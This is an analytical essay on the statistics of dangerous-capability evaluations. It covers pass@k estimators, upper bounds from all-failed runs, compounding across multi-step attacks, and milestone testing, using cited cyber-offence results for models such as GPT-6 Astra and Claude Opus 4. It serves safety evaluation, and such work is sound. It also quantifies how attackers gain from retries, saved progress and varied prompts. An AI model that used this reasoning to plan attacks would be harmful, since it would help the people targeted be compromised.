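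This may become the more useful measure as single attempts grow. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked on a real browser for 29 hours, with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), before it had a working exploit. It took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. That is one attempt by the usual definition, but it could involve far more computing than a hundred attempts at a small challenge. In outside testing in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated industrial network within its output limit, and Anthropic expects that higher limits would improve its performance. The failure is therefore evidence of what the model can do within that limit, and weaker evidence of what it could do for an attacker who can pay for more output.

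OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it no longer has an inability argument in that area. It still places Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because the model solved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from the company's research. Its description of that test does not give the number of attempts. In the cards for Astra and the earlier o3, OpenAI warns that further elicitation could bring out more capability, and it mentions better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs and different supporting software, but not more attempts.

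Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success in nine of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, and OpenAI reports that it solved six at least once. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, Astra succeeded about 66% of the time on the scenarios it solved at least once, and Sol about 45%. The newer model therefore solved more scenarios and was also more reliable on those it could solve. Irregular does not state how many attempts it made, so it is unclear whether Astra failed the remaining scenario after a few attempts or many.

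The UK AI Security Institute has also used averages. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

The table sets out the cases in which the documents give a result and a conclusion.

| Evaluator and date | Model | Task | Attempts per task | Result | Conclusion |
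|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3 | Professional-level hacking challenges | 16 | 59% at pass@12 | Below the High threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3 | Simulated retailer network, without help | 30 | 0% at pass@12 | No high risk from autonomous operations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cybench hacking challenges | 30 | 22 of 39 at pass@30 | No catastrophically risky cyber capabilities |
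| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Creative biology | 30 | Mean score of 0.45 | Weak evidence against a large increase |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Hard software repair | 10 | Average of 16.6 out of 42 | Below the checkpoint's bar |
| UK AI Security Institute, via Digital Watch, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 32-step network attack | 10 | 2 successes | Second model to complete it |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | 5 | 100%, combining attempts | Critical threshold met |
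| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 4 | 99.2% at pass@4 | Critical threshold met |
| Irregular, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Long attack scenarios | Not stated | 59% on average, 9 of 10 at least once | Meaningful risk to real systems |

### Why the scores don't compare

Anthropic's Cybench results show how a change of metric can distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges (56%) with thirty attempts at each. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran thirty trials per challenge on a slightly smaller selection but reported pass@1, which was 89%. The real improvement was probably larger than the rise from 56% to 89% suggests, because the older model got credit for a challenge if any of its thirty attempts succeeded, while the newer one was scored on its average success rate. Switching from pass@1 to pass@30 would make progress look faster than it was.

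A reader can't convert a suite's score from one number of attempts to another without the results for each task. For example, on a suite of 100 tasks, one model might always solve the same 40 and never solve the rest, while a second has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. At pass@1 they score 40% and 5%. With ten attempts per task both score about 40%, and with thirty the second reaches 79% while the first stays at 40%. An evaluator would rank the second model as much less dangerous than the first if they published only pass@1, but much more dangerous if they published only pass@30.

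Publishing only pass@1 therefore hides how much a model would gain from retries. The number can also be so low that readers take it for zero. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests on Mozilla's browser, gives results for 50 groups of crashes with five trials each. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a crash into full control of the program in 0.8% of trials, or 2 of 250. Mythos Preview managed 72.4%. Next to that figure, the older model looks incapable. But an attacker who picked one of these crashes at random for each attempt, and had the same success rate, would have a 55% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. (The test left out the browser's other defences, so a success there would not have been enough to attack a real user.)

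A large test suite doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's CyberGym results, given as pass@1 in *Section 3* of the same summary, cover 1,507 tasks. An average over that many tasks is fairly stable even with one attempt at each, but it can't show which failed tasks the model would have solved on a second or tenth try.

Publishing only pass@k hides how reliably a model succeeds, because a challenge it solves once in thirty attempts counts the same as one it solves every time. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 22 of 39 on Cybench at pass@30, though one of them may have needed far fewer attempts. That difference would matter to an attacker who pays for each run or gets only one chance before the target locks the account. A developer who tracks only pass@30 can also miss a model becoming much more dangerous to targets that allow few retries, because the score stays the same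 when the model goes from solving a challenge once in thirty attempts to solving it twenty times.

The simplest report gives the number of successes and the number of runs for each task, which avoids most of these losses. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs of the network attack, so a reader can work out that the estimated pass@1 is 20% and that a random five of the ten runs would include a success 78% of the time. The count doesn't directly measure what would happen in fifty attempts, and estimating that requires an assumption about how success grows beyond the ten runs.

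## How does success grow with more attempts, and what can a few runs show?

Estimating pass@k requires assuming that attempts at a task are independent, so that each run succeeds with the same probability p whatever happened in the others. The assumption is needed even when an attacker makes no more attempts than the evaluators did.

### Estimating pass@k from a count

The standard method comes from Chen and colleagues. Suppose evaluators run a model n times at one task and c of the runs succeed. To estimate pass@k, for any k up to n, imagine picking k of the n runs at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k runs one could pick. Of these sets, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the proportion with at least one success is

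1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This proportion is the estimate of pass@k for the task, and the score for a suite is the average over its tasks.

OpenAI used 16 runs to estimate pass@12. If two of the 16 runs succeed, C(14, 12) = 91 of the C(16, 12) = 1,820 possible sets of 12 runs contain only failures, or 5%, so the pass@12 estimate is 95%. Putting the observed success rate of one in eight into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 80%. The table gives both calculations for other counts.

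| Successes in 16 runs | Pass@12 by the standard estimator | Pass@12 from the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 54% |
| 2 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 97% |

The case for the standard estimator is that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. Any particular set of k runs, chosen before anyone sees the results, has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. Since this is true of every set, the average proportion of all-failure sets is also (1 − p)^k.

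Estimating pass@k from the observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues explain that this method amounts to drawing k runs from the pool of n and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same run can be drawn more than once, so k draws may cover fewer than k different runs, which makes them less likely to include a success.

If the model's true success rate is one in eight, its true pass@12 is 80%. Over many evaluations of 16 runs each, the standard estimator averages 80%, while calculating pass@12 directly from the observed success rate gives an average of 68%. (The observed rate equals the true rate only when exactly two runs succeed, which happens in 29% of evaluations.) Chen and colleagues report that some shortfall remains even when the number of runs is more than five times k, and that the same model can seem to improve just because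 evaluators ran it more often. In an inability argument this bias favours the developer, because the model looks less capable when the developer makes fewer runs.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. If a model's true success rate is one in eight, all 16 runs fail in about 12% of evaluations, and both methods then give an estimate of 0% for a pass@12 that is actually 80%. A single success in those 16 runs would have raised the standard estimate to 75%.

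In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive the variance of the pass@k estimate for k = 1 and k = n, where n is the number of runs. If the true success rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n for k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for k = n. With 16 runs and a true rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points for pass@1 and about 50 points for pass@16. The second figure is so large because, when k equals n, the estimate for a single task can only be 0% or 100%. Anthropic's pass@30 scores also have k equal to n, because they come from thirty runs.

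Averaging over 100 tasks of the same difficulty would reduce the noise from 50 points to 5. But some of the suites that support claims about dangerous capabilities have only a handful of tasks, so it is better to run each task more times. Chen and colleagues ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Jiang and colleagues list two critical assumptions of the method: independence and a reasonably large n relative to k. Sixteen runs for pass@12 hardly meet the second assumption.

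### Why averages mislead

Suppose a suite has two tasks, and a model succeeds at the first 20% of the time and never succeeds at the second. Its average success rate is 10%. Over ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the first task and no chance of solving the second, so its average pass@10 is 45%. Putting the 10% average into the formula would instead predict 65%.

An attacker who needs only the task that the model can do has an 89% chance of success, nearly twice the suite's true average of 45%, so neither 45% nor 65% describes the danger well.

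For a given average success rate, pass@k over a suite is highest when every task has the same rate, and it falls as the rates spread out. Real rates vary widely. Chen and colleagues show three short programming problems that their model solved 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time on a single attempt, an average of 36%. If every problem had that average rate, pass@10 would be 99%. With the actual rates it is about 63%, because the hardest problem reaches only 5% after ten attempts.

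The spread also determines when retries reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical suite of three tasks, Model A's success rates per attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and Model B's are 5%, 10% and 25%.

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 84% |
| 100 | 70% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 88% | over 99.9% |

Model A looks four times as capable as Model B on a single attempt. Within five attempts it has almost certainly solved the two tasks it is good at, and further attempts add very little to its score until there are hundreds of them. Model B is mediocre at every task, so retries help it on all of them, and it scores higher than Model A from the eleventh attempt onwards.

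This kind of reversal can occur within a single model. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the attempts more varied, and pass@100 needs only one correct attempt. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts and keeps those settings for repeated runs will therefore underestimate what it can do over many attempts. The same may be true of prompts and supporting software, which developers usually also tune for single attempts.

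### How success grew over thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of how success grows with retries. They tested small open models of the time on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on real software faults, with 250 attempts at each. It repaired 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system then available repaired 43% in one attempt.

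The gains were large, but much smaller than the formula would predict if every problem in a set had the set's average success rate. The table compares the measured scores with these predictions.

| Model and tasks | Measured with one attempt | Attempts | Predicted from the average rate | Measured with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repair | 15.9% | 250 | over 99.9% | 56% |
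| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |

Gemma-2B's few successes evidently came from a small number of problems, and it never solved most of the others, even after 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M eventually solved more than half of its 128 problems, although it would probably have solved none with a single attempt at each.

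Pass@k scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so to match them an attacker would need a way to tell which attempt is correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share solved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

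Retries can also make a weaker model better value than a stronger one. At the prices of the time, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per fault repaired 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is harmless just because attackers already have access to one with a higher pass@1.

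Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly followed exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. This means the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. The curve of this form that passes through the two DeepSeek results gives 16% for one attempt, 39% for 25, 56% for 250 and 70% for 2,500. Going from 25 to 250 attempts therefore adds 17 percentage points, and going from 250 to 2,500 adds 14. Two points can't establish that the real curve has this shape, and some of the measured curves did not follow it closely, notably that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

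### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single task is (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt, and this falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. At a success rate of 10%, it falls from 35% after ten attempts to 0.003% after a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain how a set of tasks can follow a power law when no individual task does. They first checked that this happens in the Pythia models' results on 128 competition mathematics problems. The shortfall shrank exponentially on each problem, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

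After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose success rates are well above 1/k, and has almost certainly not solved those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with success rates below 1/k, which is about 1% for a hundred attempts and about 0.1% for a thousand. How quickly the unsolved share falls with more attempts depends on how the tasks' success rates are distributed near zero.

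Schaeffer and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that for small p the density of tasks with single-attempt success rate p is close to C·p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k the negative logarithm of the average success rate over k attempts is approximately C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) depends only on b. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if this negative logarithm falls as a power law in k with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form.

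In the simplest case, a suite's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% of the tasks unsolved, and a hundred leave 1%. If every task instead had the same average success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. When b is smaller, more of the tasks have success rates very close to zero, and progress is even slower. At b = 0.2, a tenfold increase in attempts removes only about 37% of the remaining failures.

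The power law need not continue forever. If every task has a success rate of at least one in a thousand, for example, the share of tasks still unsolved begins to fall exponentially after several thousand attempts. If the model has no chance of solving some tasks, the score levels off below 100%.

In an inability argument, a slowly rising suite score is therefore not evidence that retries help little with a particular harmful task. The score rises slowly because the suite includes tasks the model hardly ever solves. If the model succeeds 2% of the time at the task an attacker cares about, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success, regardless of how the model performs on the rest of the suite.

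### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running each task ten thousand times is practical for short mathematics problems and small models, but not for hacking operations that take hours. Several groups have therefore tried to predict pass@k from far fewer than k runs.

Kazdan and colleagues criticise the obvious method of estimating pass@k for small k, plotting the estimates on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line through them. The estimates all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve may also follow a different power law from the later part, or no power law at all. In tests, this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

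A better approach is to estimate how success rates are distributed across the tasks and calculate pass@k from that distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting tasks into bins by observed success rate, with one bin for tasks whose rates were too low to measure. On synthetic data, their estimates of the power law's exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. But when Kazdan and colleagues used the method to predict pass@k itself, its predictions were consistently too low for large k, which would make a model look safer than it is.

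Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. They also give more runs to hard tasks by always picking the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. For large k, telling a success rate of zero from one in a thousand matters much more than telling 25% from 75%, which is almost useless because the model will solve both of those tasks anyway.

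On recorded sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, the method's predictions were closer to the measured values than those of the older methods. For some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. In a synthetic test with 64 tasks and only 256 runs in total, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. That test favors the new method, because the synthetic success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an even spread is itself a beta distribution. Success rates on real tasks may not follow a beta distribution.

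Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allowed a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They fitted it to five runs per task and used it to predict two measures for sixty attempts, pass^60 and the average of pass@1 through pass@60. They then compared the predictions with estimates from eighty recorded runs. Averaged over both measures, the error was 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 for a calculation from the observed rates. On two collections of mathematics problems, with between 30 and 53 tasks per test, the errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points.

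An inability argument is more likely to rest on thirty tasks than on 3,600. For a mathematics competition with thirty problems, Tironi and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the reference value for all twenty models, so the method seems to estimate its uncertainty well, but a developer could seldom draw a firm conclusion from a range that wide. The researchers recommend the standard estimator whenever evaluators have made at least k runs per task.

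*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the related problem of how risk grows with the number of queries a deployed model receives. It extrapolates from a manageable set of test queries to billions in deployment. The method suits a developer who wants to know whether any user will get a harmful result, but it does not measure one attacker's repeated attempts at one task.

### What the runs leave undetermined

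All the distribution methods rely on an assumption about tasks that evaluators have rarely seen succeed. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that without this assumption, pooled counts from n runs per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from some exceptional cases. Beyond that point, different distributions of success rates fit the counts equally well but imply different values of pass@k, even if evaluators add more tasks.

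Suppose every task in one suite has a success rate of 10%, while in another suite half the tasks are impossible and the other half have a success rate of 20%. A single run per task succeeds 10% of the time in either suite, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even with a million tasks. Yet their pass@10 scores are 65% and 45%. Two runs per task would distinguish them, because both runs succeed on 1% of the tasks in the uniform suite and 2% in the mixed one. But for any fixed number of runs per task, some pairs of different suites would still produce identical results.

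Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' recorded attempts to calculate what evaluators would have known after 16 or 64 runs per task. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Model and tasks | Range compatible with 16 runs | Range compatible with 64 runs | Value from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
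| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, school mathematics | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, competitive programming | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

Sixteen runs of the larger model on competition mathematics could not show whether a thousand attempts would leave one problem in 13 unsolved or one in 35,000. For competitive programming, pass@1000 could have been anywhere between 22% and 50%. The results for 64 runs are encouraging because the upper and lower bounds nearly meet. But these ranges assume an unlimited supply of tasks with the same mix of difficulty. A real evaluation, with a limited number of tasks, would also have sampling error.

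Singh and Singh also tested the beta distribution method on these data, using 64 runs per task and smoothed success rates, which allow that a task with no successes may still be solvable. On competition mathematics, the method predicted that 8.7% of the problems would remain unsolved for the smaller model and 4.3% for the larger one, compared with about 6.6% and 3.0% in the full data. It therefore understated what the models could do. On school mathematics, it made a proportionally much larger error in the opposite direction, predicting that only 0.001% would remain unsolved, compared with about 0.2%. One problem out of 127 had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while every other problem had a rate above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted to the many easy problems did not account for the hard one.

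An inability argument usually concerns the reverse case, where nearly every task is out of reach but one might be barely possible. A smooth curve may well miss that exception too. A prediction from a few runs is still useful for planning further tests, and methods that have accurately predicted held-out results deserve some trust. But a developer who relies on such a prediction in a safety case should state the assumed distribution and explain why the dangerous tasks would follow it. Singh and Singh recommend publishing these forecasts separately from direct estimates, along with the range consistent with the runs alone.

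### When every attempt fails

Developers who make inability arguments hope to see no successes. If n independent runs at a task all fail, the usual 95% upper limit on p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is the value at which all n runs would fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the limit is about 3/n, so after a hundred failed runs it is about 3%.

If p is at its upper limit, an attacker who makes n attempts fails every time with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5%. So n failed runs, however large n is, cannot exclude a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in n attempts.

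To support a useful limit, evaluators have to make many more runs than the attacker will. If the developer wants to hold an attacker with K attempts to a 5% chance of success, (1 − p)^K must be at least 0.95, but n failed runs establish only that (1 − p)^n is at least 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.95 gives n/K = 58.4, so the developer needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. A 50% limit would take about four failed runs per attempt, and a 1% limit about 298.

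| Failed runs, with no successes | Upper limit on p | Highest chance for an attacker with 10 attempts | Highest chance for an attacker with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 585 | 0.51% | 5% | 40% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

OpenAI's o3 failed all 30 trials on the simulated retailer network. Those failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 9.5%, which would give an attacker with twelve attempts a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. They don't make a rate that high likely, and the true rate may have been zero. A developer can have other good reasons to think it was zero, such as failures on much easier tasks, but the 30 failures alone can't establish it.

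Even very large evaluations can't rule out success by someone who makes many attempts. In the data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no successes in 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 programming problems. For any one of those problems, the upper limit on the chance of success is still 26% over 1,000 attempts, and it stays below 5% only up to 171 attempts. Running that many attempts is impractical for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit. If each attempt at a comparable task took that long, the 59 failed runs needed to limit an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt to 5% would take ten weeks if run one after another.

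Pooling failures across tasks saves effort, but it gives an upper limit only on the average success rate. Thirty failed runs on each of 20 tasks make 600 failures, which would limit the success rate to 0.5% if it were the same for every task. But a model with a 9.5% success rate on one task and no chance on the rest would still fail all 600 runs 5% of the time. The limit for any single task therefore remains 9.5%, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can find the easiest task.

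### What independence leaves out

These calculations treat p as a fixed property of the model and the task, but Singh and Singh point out that it is a property of the whole test. Changing the prompt, time limit or scoring program changes p. A hundred failures with one prompt therefore put an upper limit on the success rate for that prompt only, and an attacker may use another. Failures can also have a common cause, such as a broken task. A thousand such runs provide little more evidence than one, but the formula for a zero-success result would still give an upper limit of 0.3%.

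Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, because p then changes between attempts. For a task with several steps, p is the chance of completing every step in one run. Someone who can retry a single step can have a far higher chance of completing the task.

Varying the approach can help an attacker even if they learn nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose half of all plausible prompts never work on a task and the other half work 20% of the time. If attackers each pick one prompt at random and use it for ten attempts, 45% of them will succeed at least once. If they pick a new prompt at random for every attempt, 65% will. An evaluator who repeats a single prompt has a 50% chance of choosing one that never works, in which case every run will fail, however many there are.

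## How does success compound across the steps of an attack?

A serious attack usually requires several steps to succeed in sequence. An intruder might have to find a vulnerable server, break into it, steal a password, use the password on a second machine and then take control of the whole network. Until now, p has been the chance of completing every step in one run. That chance can be tiny even when no single step is very hard. How much retries raise it depends on whether a failed step sends the attacker back to the beginning.

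### Starting again or retrying a step

Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all five with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. An attacker who makes ten attempts, starting from the first step each time, has a 2.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the attacker can instead save progress and repeat only the failed step, ten tries per step give a 97.2% chance of passing any one step (1 − 0.7^10) and an 87% chance of passing all five (0.972^5). Either way, the attacker makes at most fifty tries at individual steps. The average number of tries is also similar, about 14 when starting again and 15 when saving progress, because nine in ten full attempts end at the first or second step. An attacker who always had to start again would need about 830 full attempts to reach 87%.

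For an attack with m steps and success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, the chance of at least one success in k full attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^k.

With saved progress and up to r tries at each step, the chance of completing the attack is

(1 − (1 − p₁)^r) × (1 − (1 − p₂)^r) × … × (1 − (1 − pₘ)^r).

An attacker who starts over after each failure has to complete every step in a single run. The chance of doing so is the product of the steps' success rates, which is tiny when those rates are low, and retries have to make up for it. If progress is saved, the attacker can retry only the step that failed, which raises each step's success rate before the rates are multiplied. The table applies both formulas to the five-step attack.

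| Full attempts, or tries per step | Starting again each time | Saving progress after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 87% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 22% | over 99.9% |

Saving progress matters most when the difficulty is spread over many steps. If four of an attack's five steps each succeed 90% of the time and the last succeeds only 1% of the time, ten full attempts give a 6.4% chance of success and ten tries at each step give a 9.6% chance. The difference is small because about two thirds of full attempts reach the last step, so saving progress adds only three or four tries at it. If all five steps succeed only 1% of the time, saving progress makes success about 8,000 times more likely, but the chance rises only from one in a billion to one in 125,000.

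The limit of ten tries per step is also somewhat artificial. An attacker with fifty tries in total would use them wherever they were needed and complete the five-step attack more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker gets these gains only if it keeps its progress after a failed step. Developers of ordinary AI agents already build software that saves progress in this way. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on restoring agents after errors, compares restarting a task from its first step with restoring a checkpoint from just before the failed step. In its tests, an agent that failed at the eighth step could keep its work from the first seven. But a checkpoint restores only what the attacker controls, so a copy of the agent's files won't bring back access to a server whose owner has noticed the intrusion and changed the password.

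The attacker also needs a signal that each step has worked. Without one, an attacker who tries the first step ten times can't know which of the ten results to build on. Picking a result at random at every step would complete the attack 0.24% of the time, no more often than a single full attempt. An intruder can usually tell at once whether a step has worked, but in a laboratory project a mistake in an early step may not show until the end.

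### Testing one milestone at a time

The same multiplication makes it hard for evaluators to measure how often a whole attack succeeds. If a model completes an attack 0.24% of the time, they would have to run it about 400 times to expect one success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing the steps separately. They divide a task into ordered milestones, start the agent at each one with the earlier ones already completed, and multiply the success rates.

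*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a detailed critique of that work, illustrates the advantage of testing milestones separately with a task of two milestones, each with a success rate of one in twenty. About 95 of a hundred full runs fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If evaluators instead run each milestone a hundred times, they use roughly the same computing power, and the variance of the estimated overall success rate falls by a factor of 9.5.

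One of DeepMind's tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed. The bound is the top of a 97.5% Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at each milestone. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a much weaker 97.5% upper limit of about 9%.

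The multiplication is valid only if the agent has to pass every milestone in the prescribed order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using a hundred full runs of each task and a hundred runs at each milestone. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they scored only the final answer, the method consistently underestimated success, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

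This is because agents can succeed in ways the milestones leave out. In another DeepMind task, an agent had to sign up for an online service before installing a software package, though either order would have worked. An agent may also skip a milestone, guess its answer or complete it without reporting it. In one of the critique's own mathematics problems, the intended solution used kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The method suits a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where it is hard to imagine any order other than downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address.

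Counting only successes along the planned route makes a model look safer than it is, because an attacker cares only about the final outcome. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding by the planned route and a 5% chance by an unplanned one. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% if only the planned route counts and 46% if either does.

For milestones that a model never passes, Phuong and colleagues have a human expert help it. The model proposes several actions at each turn, and the expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that looks useful. If that is the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the model's first proposal is always right, the estimate is halved each turn and falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten turns. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on all their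 tasks and hardly correlated with the true rates.

### What forty failures say about many attempts

The bound of 1 in 2,700 covers a single complete attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what the same kind of record implies about an attacker who keeps trying. A "clean sheet" is a milestone test in which every run failed, and the paper shows that its value depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure.

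Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as a chain of milestones, with save points after some, all or none of them. Each try at a milestone uses one unit of the attacker's budget. A success moves the agent forward, while a failure sends it back to the last save point. The agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. It may learn, change its approach or get help from a person, but whatever has happened earlier, its chance of passing a milestone must never exceed the success rate that evaluators would measure from the prepared state. They call this limit the transport assumption and emphasise that the test does not check it.

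Under these conditions they limit the chance of completing k milestones within a budget of B tries. If every failure erases all progress, the chance is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

because success requires k consecutive tries to work, and there are B − k + 1 positions for such a run. If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, the successes can fall on any k of the B tries, so the limit becomes

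C(B, k) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

With four milestones and forty tries, there are 37 possible positions for a run of four but 91,390 ways to choose four tries.

Save points change the evaluator's workload just as much. For four milestones and a low target risk, the number of failed runs an evaluator needs grows with the fourth root of the number of tries the attacker gets if there are no save points, but in direct proportion to it if every milestone is saved. Suppose an attacker gets a million tries and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the attacker's chance of success is at most one in 10,000. The evaluator would need about 1,200 failed runs without save points and about 16 million with every milestone saved.

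When an attacker's progress is saved at only some milestones, most of the testing should go to the longest stretches between save points. At a 5% success rate, a single milestone takes twenty tries on average, while three in a row without a save point take more than 8,000. A persistent attacker will almost certainly get past the single milestone, so evidence about it adds little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the target risk is very small, it is most efficient to divide the test runs equally among the milestones in the stretches that are still hard to complete within the attacker's budget.

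They then reanalyse the forty failures on "Implement paper". If each failure erases all progress, these results support a risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 tries, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit falls to ten tries. At least four of those ten must succeed for the attack to work, so at most six can fail. The table shows how these limits change with the number of test runs.

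| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Tries covered if failure erases all progress | Tries covered if progress is saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the test from ten to twenty runs per milestone covers about fourteen times as many tries in one case and about twice as many in the other. A developer who reports only that the model failed forty times therefore leaves out the most important assumption, which is which of the two cases applies.

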